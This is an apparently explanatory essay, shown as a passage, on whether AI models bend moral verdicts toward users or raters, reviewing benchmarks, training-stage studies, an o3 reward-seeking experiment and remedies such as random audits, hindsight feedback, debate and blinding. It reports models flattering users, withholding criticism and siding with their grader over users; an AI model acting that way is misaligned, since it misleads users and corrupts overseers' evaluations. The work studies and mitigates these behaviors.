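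The training formula still applies, because it uses only the scores. A lean toward the user's side is also still fairly easy to recognise, since a model that tells each side of the same quarrel that they are not at fault is usually inconsistent on any moral theory. It is harder to call a lean toward the rater pool's views an error, because that depends on Coyne's question of whether raters are giving evidence or have authority.

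### When the audience is right

Users are often right, and a model should agree with them when they are. *Pander Score* (2026) therefore counts a model as pandering on a factual claim only if its support for the claim follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies. The same distinction applies to the quarrel. A milder verdict is reasonable if the mother adds the fact that she left money for a pizza, but not if she only sounds more certain that she did nothing wrong.

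Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreeable answers was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the preference was about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This weakens the common explanation that raters simply like flattery. But they point out that even if raters prefer agreement for good reasons, a model trained on their ratings may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

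Suppose users are right in 80% of prompts, and raters choose the correct answer 73% of the time whether or not it agrees with the user. The reward model can detect whether an answer agrees with the user but not whether the user is right. Agreeing answers win 64% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher everywhere. With β = 1, a model that backed mistaken users 40% of the time before training would back them 54% of the time afterwards, even though every rater favoured the truth. This is more likely to happen with moral questions than with arithmetic, because a reward model has less information for telling sound moral claims from unsound ones.

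## Do today's AI models bend moral verdicts toward their audience, and did approval training cause it?

AI models bend their moral verdicts toward the person asking. How far they bend depends on the model, how the question is asked, and whether the person uses an app or a programming interface. The cause is harder to establish. Raters reward agreement somewhat, but in the three families of open models that researchers have tracked through training, most of this tendency appeared before preference training began.

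### The same quarrel from both sides

The best-known test is ELEPHANT, a benchmark that draws on a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who was at fault. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The top comment said that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their trash home. On average, the models judged 42% of the blamed posters not at fault, and individual models ranged from 18% to 65%.

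A model can disagree with the forum without flattering anyone, so these figures mix sycophancy with ordinary differences of opinion. ELEPHANT's two-sided test, which includes the quarrel over dinner, largely avoids this problem. It uses 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling both sides of one conflict, and measures how often a model clears both tellers when it judges each story separately.

In the spring of 2026, Klem and Peters put 1,000 of these pairs to four models, both through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use and through the consumer apps, where an automated web browser typed the same questions. The table shows how often each model cleared both tellers.

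| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The developers of all four have since released newer models. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers.

A single figure in this table is hard to interpret. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would clear both tellers in 25% of pairs, more often than three of these models did through the API. In the apps, three repetitions gave the same result for 91% of pairs, so the verdicts there weren't random. But a model can be arbitrary in a consistent way, and a lenient model might clear both tellers because it rarely blames anyone. The differences within each row are easier to interpret, because the stories and the named model were the same. Three of the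 four models cleared both tellers roughly twice as often in the app as through the API.

Apps add hidden instructions, often to make the model sound warmer. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature made the difference, but OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o suggests that instructions matter. Before withdrawing the flattering update in April 2025, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, listed training and instructions among the things to fix. Some of a model's lean toward its audience may therefore come from the product built around it.

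DeepSeek moved the other way. Klem and Peters suggest that its app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which would favor consistent judgments. That explanation is unconvincing because DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82% of pairs when used through the API.

The two-sided test has the advantage of needing no grader. ELEPHANT also measures softer behaviors, such as validating the user's feelings and hedging criticism, and uses GPT-4o to grade them. When Klem and Peters compared its grades with those of two human annotators, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator on only 59% to 70% of replies, depending on the behavior.

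### Criticism that disappears when the user is listening

To tell leniency from sycophancy, researchers can compare what a model thinks of an act when nobody in the conversation committed it with what it tells the person who did. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, did this with 200 posts from the same forum and seven models:

1. They showed the model a post and asked it to comment on the narrator's actions. They did this with five different wordings and took the majority verdict as the model's independent judgment.
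2. They sent the model the same post as a message from a user, with no further instruction.
3. GPT-4.1 read each reply and decided whether it implied that the narrator had done wrong.

In one post, the narrator is a juror who recognizes the defendant as a former college bully, says nothing, and pushes the jury toward a conviction. A model asked to evaluate the narrator called this highly unethical and potentially illegal, but when the user was the juror, it said that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial."

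All seven models withheld criticism from users, and they rarely added any. These counts follow from the percentages that Li and colleagues report:

| Model | Posts criticized independently | Of these, criticism withheld from the user | Criticism added for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 of 200 | 52 (28%) | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 143 of 200 | 58 (41%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 175 of 200 | 81 (46%) | 1 |

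The instructions may explain part of the gap, because only the first step explicitly asked for an evaluation. But people post on this forum to ask whether they were wrong, so a reply that gives no judgment leaves their question unanswered.

Li and colleagues also tested models on 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. Models that disagreed with an opinion either found some merit in it or took no position when replying to its author. They almost never claimed to agree. In the terms used earlier for newspapers, this is more filtering than distortion, and a user would find it harder to notice than a reversed verdict.

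Telling a model about the user's mood widened the gap. Adding to the model's instructions that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of criticism withheld by an average of 13 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10 points and joy by 8. Going easier on someone who is lonely may be kind, but that doesn't explain why joy had a similar effect.

Any personal context may make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave 14 models claims that needed correction or qualification, some of them moral. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. Matching the user's known views would not alone explain why someone else's conversation increased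 agreement.

### When models hold their ground

Models tend to yield more to moral views close to their own than to distant ones. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded each answer on a seven-point scale. They then reminded the model of its answer and showed it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. If that position was no more than two points from the model's answer, the models typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap. If it was four or more points away, they closed only 7% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the suggested position in 157 trials with positions this distant. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and yielded more to distant views.

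Wang and Koch argue that a model that valued agreement for its own sake would follow any view, however distant. But the models' resistance to distant views looks weaker in absolute terms. Closing 30% to 50% of a two-point gap moves the answer by 0.6 to 1 point, and closing 7% to 24% of a five-point gap moves it by 0.35 to 1.2 points. The models seem to have moved a similar distance in both cases, which is a larger share of the smaller gap.

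Some of this movement may also be reasonable, because the models were shown an argument and had no answer key. In another experiment, Wang and Koch invented a position and told models that it was their own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. The models were generally most influenced when told the position was their own, which is strange but isn't flattery of the user.

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models pictures of people's behavior, asked whether it was morally wrong, and then, without giving a reason, disagreed with whatever the model had answered. Open models changed their verdict on 34% of the pictures in one set and 43% in another. Proprietary models did so on 7% and 16%, and GPT-4o on 3% and 9%.

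Not all of these reversals are deference. After the objection, one small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, judged all 600 pictures in the second set morally wrong. It had first judged 73% of them acceptable, so its reversal rate was 73%. The rate would have been the same if the user's opinion had played no part. A reversal under pressure is evidence of user-matching only if the new verdict depends on what the user thinks.

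### The case for blaming approval training

Researchers have suspected for several years that raters teach models to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic in four kinds of writing task. In the data they examined, people choosing between answers were more likely to pick one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting answers for high reward-model scores sometimes led to less truthful answers.

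Later work, including the data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues in the previous section, suggests the raters' preference is fairly weak. In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues also found that preference data rewarded socially sycophantic answers, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe those differences as small. Even a small preference can matter, because training can amplify it.

GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company making a model more sycophantic by changing its training. OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals. It believes that a new signal from users' clicks and other changes in the April 2025 update together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

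This is good evidence that users' approval can push a model toward agreement, but it doesn't show how much of the shift approval caused. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company gave only an early assessment of their combined effect. Its launch process didn't test for sycophancy, so it had little basis for comparing the model before and after the changes. Its account also implies that reinforcement learning can reduce sycophancy, since the primary reward signal had been reducing it.

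OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, ran a more controlled experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers change the model's beliefs by training it on made-up documents, which say that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. If the documents said only that the grader likes a certain style of code, a model that started using that style might be trying to score well, or it might have inferred that users like the style too.

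The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This shows that reinforcement learning can make a model respond to what it believes about its judge, much as strategic advisors do in the economic models. But the experiment didn't involve moral verdicts, and the model favored its grader over its users. If the same thing happens with moral questions, that would be evidence of a lean toward the rater pool at least as much as of sycophancy. Such a model would flatter users only if it believed its grader rewarded flattery.

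### Following three models through training

If preference training causes sycophancy, a model should be much less sycophantic just before that training than just after. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests this in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published versions saved after each training stage.

The study made nine comparisons across three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The first three rows below show the nine comparisons, and the last shows ELEPHANT's two-sided test, which the headline figures exclude.

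| Before → after preference training | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct factual answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates, hedges or accepts the user's framing | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |
| Clears both sides of a quarrel | 71.0% → 47.0% | 81.1% → 87.6% | 97.5% → 99.4% |

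The results for moral verdicts are as mixed as the other results. Preference training made two of the models more likely to clear both sides and made SmolLM3 much less likely to. SmolLM3 also gave usable verdicts less often after training, but that explains only a small part of the drop in how often it cleared both sides.

The researchers also looked for the source of the lean in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes answers that agree with the user from those that disagree, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Example answers activated it about as strongly as preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were collections of example answers.

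Measured the same way, however, the answers marked as preferred activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three families. So the preference data did favor sycophancy, even though the models didn't always become more sycophantic after training on it.

The largest later increase came in a training stage that didn't use raters. After preference training, OLMo 3 was rewarded for answers that could be automatically verified as correct, and its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Rewarding correct answers on some questions evidently doesn't prevent a model from becoming more agreeable on others.

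### How much the open models can tell us

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that a model is neutral until raters bias it. They are weaker evidence about how much approval training contributes to the lean in commercial models.

The percentages partly hide the effect of preference training, because several scores were already close to their maximum, where even a strong effect changes them little. Tülu 3's rise from 97.5% to 99.4% multiplies the odds of clearing both sides by about four. By the training formula in the previous section, the same change in odds would raise a model from 40% to 74%. OLMo 3's change would raise that model to only 52%, and SmolLM3's would lower it to 19%. The figure for Tülu 3 rests on a few dozen pairs, though, and may reflect only a habit of answering "not at fault".

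The example answers may also have been written to please. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that a sizable share came from more powerful models that had themselves been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models secondhand. As a first check, the researchers scored a separate collection of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophancy pattern less than the small models' own training data did. This is some evidence against the idea, but it doesn't show what the more powerful models had learned from their own raters.

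People may also write or choose training examples with an audience in mind. OpenAI describes its own examples as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", and someone has to decide which responses are ideal. If developers choose examples because people like such answers, training on them is a form of approval training.

The three families' preference training also differed from GPT-4o's. It made one pass through fixed sets of answer pairs. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new answers and the reward signals keep scoring them. That gives the model more chances to learn which kinds of agreement score well.

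The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To settle the question for the most widely used models, researchers would need the training data and the versions saved after each training stage, and the companies that make these models don't publish either.

Several stages of training probably contribute. Models pick up much of their agreeableness from text and example answers. Approval training can then strengthen it, as it probably did in GPT-4o, or weaken it, as it did in SmolLM3. A developer who fixed only the raters' incentives would probably still have a sycophantic model.

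### Do the predictions hold?

The theory predicts that approval training adds more lean on questions that raters can't check. The first two rows of the last table give this some support. Averaged over the three families, preference training made models drop correct facts less often, by 2.6 points, and agree with users' opinions more often, by 3.1 points. But these differences are small and come from only three models. Quarrels are just as hard to check, yet they don't follow the pattern because of the large drop in SmolLM3.

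Raters' choices give similar support. On contested claims, where there is real evidence or expert opinion on both sides, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favored the more agreeable answer more strongly if the claim was moral than if it was factual:

| Margin for the more agreeable answer | Contested moral claims | Contested factual claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14.7 points | 9.8 points |
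| Chatbot Arena | 19.6 points | 7.8 points |
| Community Alignment | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |

The effect goes in the predicted direction in all three datasets. But raters can't easily check contested facts either, so something other than ease of checking must explain the difference. People may care more about having their moral views accepted.

Wang and Koch repeated their experiment with 17 factual questions. In three of the four models, the distance of the suggested answer no longer had a clear effect, and the fourth, Qwen-3.7-Max, didn't move toward the wrong answer. This fits the prediction too, but Wang and Koch had kept only questions on which the models already favored the right answer. The models may have resisted because the answers could be checked during training or because the models were already confident in them.

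The prediction about confidence has only indirect support. In Wang and Koch's main experiment, a view on the other side of the scale could be close to the model's own answer only if that answer was near the middle. Their finding that models adopt nearby views therefore fits the idea that models shift toward their audience most when they have no firm position, although Wang and Koch tried to separate the two effects statistically. A direct test would measure a model's confidence in each verdict before preference training, then check which verdicts the training changed.

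### The lean that these tests can't detect

Nearly all these experiments vary something about the user, such as who tells the story, whether the user is present, or what the user believes, so any lean toward the raters' own views cancels out of the comparison.

Models' fixed views differ, though we don't know why. When Li and colleagues asked for independent judgments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticized 94% of the narrators and the small Qwen 2.5 criticized 58%. Both models judged the same posts, and neither was talking to the person who wrote them. Whatever the right answers are, at least one of these models must be far from them. Raters could have caused the difference, but so could the text that the models learned from, the example answers or the companies' own guidelines.

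This also complicates the test of withheld criticism, which treats the independent judgment as the standard. Claude criticized 188 narrators when discussing them as strangers but only 136, or 68% of all the narrators, when replying to them as users. If about 68% were in fact in the wrong, Claude's replies to users would blame roughly the right number of people, and its independent judgments would be too harsh. A model that learned from its raters to judge strictly, but also learned to go easy on its users, could therefore look balanced in conversation.

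The strongest evidence that raters matter comes from experiments that change the raters. Ali and colleagues ran such an experiment but didn't measure moral verdicts. Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that verdicts could differ too, because training on Chatbot Arena would reward agreement with invalid moral claims, while training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it. But the datasets differ in more than their raters, so we can't yet attribute the difference to the raters' moral views.

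The method that Apollo Research and OpenAI used on o3 could help here, since it doesn't depend on what the user says. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that its graders hold strict views about parents' duties, and another on documents saying that they hold relaxed ones. If the two copies judged the mother in the dinner quarrel differently, with the story and the user unchanged, that would show the model fitting its verdicts to what it believes its graders think. The test would miss a lean that the model had absorbed as its own view of what parents owe their children, because that lean wouldn't depend on its beliefs about the graders.

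## Can checking remove the incentive when moral answers cannot be looked up?

In the newspaper model, when a question has two possible answers, a newspaper does best by reporting honestly once readers are likely enough to learn the truth. Nobody can look up who was at fault in the quarrel over dinner, so evaluators who want the same effect on an AI moral judge need a substitute for that feedback. They could check the facts behind a verdict, test the judge on cases with a settled answer, ask the audience again later, or have a rival argue against the verdict. A substitute works only if it brings in evidence that doesn't depend on what the audience already believes, because otherwise the judge can pass by agreeing with the audience.

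People can struggle to tell an accurate advisor from an inaccurate one unless they see the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model. With some participants the model argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and with others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they learned to rely on the accurate model (67% of the time) far more than on the inaccurate one (21%). When they didn't, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Participants had little knowledge to test the model against, since students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right. On moral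 questions, people usually have an opinion to test an AI judge against, but an agreeable judge can pass that test by matching their opinion.

### The facts behind the verdict

Many moral verdicts rest on factual claims. Whether you should give to a charity depends on what it does with the money, and whether a punishment is justified may depend on whether it deters anyone. Evaluators could list the factual claims in a verdict and have someone look them up without seeing the verdict.

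Checking the facts behind a moral judgment brings in outside evidence. It can cover a large share of questions about policy, medicine or charity, but very little of a family quarrel, where the only evidence is usually one person's story. A judge can also state only true facts and still slant the judgment by leaving others out, so the person checking should ask what is missing.

Checking facts in some cases won't keep a judge honest in the others if the judge can tell which cases will be checked. Suppose evaluators check everything in half the cases and nothing in the rest. The average rate of 50% would be enough for many of the newspapers in the earlier examples, but the judge still has no reason to be honest in the unchecked half. For example, rewarding verified answers didn't stop OLMo 3 from becoming more agreeable about users' opinions.

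### Cases with a settled answer

Evaluators could instead hide cases that nearly everyone agrees on among the open ones, and score the judge only on the agreed cases. They can do this as often as they like. If the judge can't tell which cases are scored, it has to treat them all the same way.

A judge that copies the audience will pass a test on settled cases, because the audience knows those answers too. It may even do better than an honest judge. Suppose a judge that relies on its own evidence gets 97% of settled cases right, and a copier gets all of them right. The copier is then 4.6 times as likely to get a perfect score on 50 such cases.

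Settled cases are also easy to spot. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, left them out of a test of how well models defend their verdicts, because an obvious answer makes the defence trivial. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that models generally beat non-experts on standard moral scenarios, but warns that such scenarios point out the morally relevant features in advance. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, made the task harder by adding irrelevant details to 1,000 cases, then checked whether models still picked out the same relevant features. Their results were more favourable to models than most earlier research. Extra detail makes a settled case harder to recognise, but a copier can still pass because the audience's answer hasn't changed.

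A settled case can reveal a lean toward an audience's views only when that audience gets the case wrong. To test for a lean toward the user's views, an evaluator can easily write a prompt in which the user defends the wrong side. Testing for a lean toward the raters' views requires a case that the raters get wrong. Lynching would have been such a case for raters in the American South of the 1930s, but the correct answer would have had to come from outside the region. Evaluators today can't easily tell which of their own moral views belong in such a test.

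### Asking the audience again

People sometimes change their minds about a moral question, but simply waiting and asking them again is a weak check on an answer that pleased them at first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six different dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. Participants changed 49% of their ratings on a seven-point scale, but only 14% of ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. If a judge had copied people's first answers, their second answers would have contradicted it in about one case in seven. Some of those contradictions would have been noise, since the dilemmas were the same and the researchers had given participants no new information.

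New information could make the later opinion more useful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built this into approval training for chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. The shopping version works like this:

1. A simulated shopper, played by a larger AI model, asks the chatbot about three products. The shopper needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot can see which products have it.
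2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase met the shopper's need.
4. Only then does the shopper choose between two conversations with the chatbot.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

Ordinary approval training skips step 3. To compare the methods, Liang and colleagues had 200 people try chatbots trained in each way:

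| | Trained on immediate opinions | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Buyers counted as regretting a purchase if they wanted to return it. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings were almost useless for telling good advice from bad.

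The method works because a chatbot can raise a shopper's hopes but can't change the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. The benefit may extend beyond shopping, though the evidence is thin. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the chatbot trained on hindsight scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the one trained on immediate opinions and 0.685 for the original model.

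Moral advice has consequences too. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people talked with an AI model for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. A developer could ask such users a month later how things turned out, or simulate the outcome for almost any case. If the model tells the mother she did nothing wrong, the simulation might show her teenager refusing to speak to her for a week.

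That would be new evidence about how hurt the teenager was, but it wouldn't show who was at fault, and the mother would still judge it by her own values. Other people's reactions can also bring the audience's existing beliefs back into the check. A Southern editor who condemned lynching and lost subscribers for it might well have looked back on the editorial as a mistake. An accurate simulation of those readers would have given the same bad feedback. Hindsight is therefore a good check on the predictions in moral advice, such as whether an apology will mend a friendship, but a poor check on the moral verdict.

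### Advice that leaves nothing to judge

People in the shopping study who didn't buy anything learned nothing new. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) shows how an expert can exploit this. If an analyst advises against investing in a start-up and the investor agrees, nobody finds out whether the investment would have made money. A referee whose advice leads a journal to reject a paper can also be fairly sure that nobody will question the decision.

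Suppose an investor gives a start-up a 40% chance of being sound and will invest if that rises above 50%. An analyst whose evidence is right 80% of the time finds that the start-up is sound, and should now be 73% sure of it. The analyst can:

- *Recommend it.* The investor puts money in and learns the truth, so the advice has a 73% chance of proving right.
- *Advise against it.* The investor never learns the truth and can judge the advice only by the prior and the analyst's usual accuracy. These make it look 86% likely to be right.

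The analyst looks better by giving advice that is probably wrong. If the truth always came out, this analyst would be honest for any prior between 20% and 80%. When the truth comes out only after an investment, the range shrinks to 50% to 80%. Below 50%, a rational investor expects the analyst to advise against every start-up and learns nothing from the advice.

In this model, the audience judges untested advice by its own prior beliefs, so caution improves an advisor's reputation when the audience already leans toward doing nothing. In the earlier model of the cautious doctor, safe advice left the doctor's reputation unchanged.

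A good reputation can make the problem worse. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. Suppose the investor will go ahead if their confidence in the start-up is above 25%. If an analyst who is right 65% of the time advises against it, the investor's confidence falls only to 26%. The investor still goes ahead, and the outcome shows whether the advice was right, so the analyst does best to be honest. An analyst who is right 80% of the time can lower the investor's confidence to 14%, which prevents the investment and therefore any test of the advice. Adding a second expert helps if one expert could otherwise prevent the test alone, but can hurt if it takes two to prevent it.

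Newspapers can avoid judgment by staying silent. In 1998, the editor of Newsweek held back a reporter's story about President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, later explaining that a mistake could have been a mortal blow to the magazine's reputation. The much less influential Drudge Report published the story. *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2018) uses this example to introduce a model in which printing a scandal may trigger an investigation but printing routine news never does. Newspapers then have an incentive to stay silent even when readers have no prior leaning either way. Silence becomes more common as investigations become more likely, because only printing a scandal can trigger one, and less common when newspapers face competition.

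Cautious moral advice can have the same advantage. Suppose a user suspects a colleague of falsifying safety records and asks an AI model what to do. If the model says to report the colleague, an inquiry may prove the suspicion wrong. A user told to stay out of it will probably never learn whether the suspicion was right, and will think the advice was sensible if they were already reluctant to get involved. Caution has this advantage only when raters score advice after seeing what happens, because no advice has been tested if they score it straight away. Hindsight feedback could therefore reduce flattery but make models more likely to advise inaction.

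A simulation can get around this by also showing what would have happened if the user had acted. Liang and colleagues tested a version of their method that gave the simulated shopper all the hindsight information. For a moral question, the rater would see how both reporting the colleague and staying silent would have turned out. Some consequences of inaction are visible without a simulation, as when the colleague's falsified records later cause an accident and the user remembers the advice.

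### Letting a rival attack the verdict

In AI safety research, *debate* means having two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker model, decides which is right. Evaluators can run a debate on any moral verdict without knowing the answer. Each model also has a reason to mention whatever the other left out.

Debate has helped people judge factual questions on which they began with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. With a single AI advisor, which argued for the truth only half the time, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. Debate's advantage over the single advisor was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views but only 5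 among sceptics, and the advantage among sceptics could have been due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement on little-known scientific topics. Their experiments included 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still not much better than guessing between two answers. A single advisor made no significant difference. Results were mixed when AI models acted as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall wasn't statistically significant.

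These results make debate a promising way to check the factual claims behind a verdict. The verdict itself is harder to check, because the person deciding still has to weigh both sides' arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions with an AI model as judge and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role. It couldn't measure whether the debates led to better answers, because it had no correct answers to compare them with. Henselmans and colleagues raise the same objection to using debate on contested moral questions.

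A debate can also end in agreement for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models discuss the 1,000 quarrels from the Reddit forum that most divided its commenters. They instructed the models not to change their verdicts just to reach a consensus. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed immediately on 54% of the quarrels and came to agree on another 29%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so nearly all of the later agreements were on its original verdict. It was also the more lenient model, initially clearing the poster in 85% of cases, compared with 51% for Gemini. A developer who treated the final consensus as a check would mostly have adopted GPT-4.1's verdicts, which were usually the ones posters wanted to hear. When the models spoke in turn, the order also strongly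 affected the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

Exposing weak reasons can still be useful. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI model's moral advice if the justification was bad. But a good-sounding justification is weak evidence of a good verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models used sophisticated moral language in almost every dilemma, and that some gave reasons that didn't match the action they chose. A rival could test whether a model applies its reasons consistently. For example, if the model clears the mother because parents deserve a night out, the rival can ask whether it would give that reason the same weight when the teenager tells the story.

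### Which verdicts to check

Evaluators can't check every verdict, so it seems sensible to start with the ones that look odd, but checking those first gives the judge a reason to conform. Cheng and Reshidi showed this for answers on a scale, and the newspaper model gives a similar result for verdicts with only two options.

Take the newspaper from the earlier examples, whose readers are 70% sure that the mayor is guilty. It has evidence of innocence and is 80% sure that the evidence is right. If readers expect honesty, about 37% of all headlines will be "innocent". Auditors who can establish the truth have the resources to check that many:

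| How auditors choose | Expected reputation after printing "innocent" | After printing "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Every "innocent" headline and no "guilty" ones | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| 37% of all headlines, at random | 8.7% | 7.9% |

Under the first policy, the newspaper gains by printing "guilty" against its evidence, even though auditors check every surprising headline. The second policy uses the same number of checks but makes honesty the better choice. To discourage conformity, auditors must check the headlines that readers expect, because otherwise a false headline that agrees with readers never hurts the newspaper.

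This suggests that the verdicts of AI moral judges should be selected for audit at random, before anyone has read them. That is an inference from these models, and none of the studies described here tests it. Random selection would rule out auditing only the verdicts that users complain about, since people rarely complain when told they were right. It would also rule out having people review only the cases where AI graders disagree, a common way to save effort in training. Henselmans and colleagues used this method in their evaluation, where two AI graders agreed about 90% of the time on whether a defence had failed. The method is reasonable for measuring finished models, but a model trained on such scores could learn any bias the graders shared without human reviewers catching it.

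Evaluators can still check odd verdicts more often, since those may well contain more mistakes. In the newspaper example, auditors who check every "innocent" headline can restore honesty by also checking about 16% of the "guilty" ones. On graded questions the two checking rates may have to be much closer, since in Cheng and Reshidi's main example, checking surprising answers even slightly more often was enough to produce some conformity.

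Random audits don't help if the auditors share the audience's moral views. On questions of degree, some exaggeration would also probably remain, as it does under constant checking in Cheng and Reshidi's model. For example, if a user thinks a lie was trivial, a judge trained to look more reliable than it is might call the lie slightly worse than the judge's evidence supports.

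## Does it help to hide the audience's view from the judge, or to stop rewarding approval?

Evaluators who can't check a moral verdict can still limit what the judge knows about its audience, or how much it gains by pleasing them. An airline employee with no hint of the manager's opinion will report an honest finding, except that it will still lean toward any bias all the managers share. Hiding the user's view from an AI moral judge should likewise stop it from leaning toward that view, but not toward views common among its raters. Rewarding approval less can limit both leans, but the judge must then learn which verdicts to give from something else.

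### Hiding which side the user is on

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash up straight after dinner or leave the dishes to soak overnight. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts in full and asked the model to pick a side. For each dispute, the prompts differed only in the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's.

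Calling an account "my side" instead of "their side" raised GPT-4.1's log odds of favouring that party by 9.3 on average, enough to turn a 1% chance into 99%. For the small Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was 16.1. Labelling the parties with random letters necessarily removes this effect, because the model then gets the same prompt whichever party is asking.

Asking the models to disregard the label worked much less well. Qwen's shift toward the user stayed above 11 with every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 when the researchers told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When they told it not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.9.

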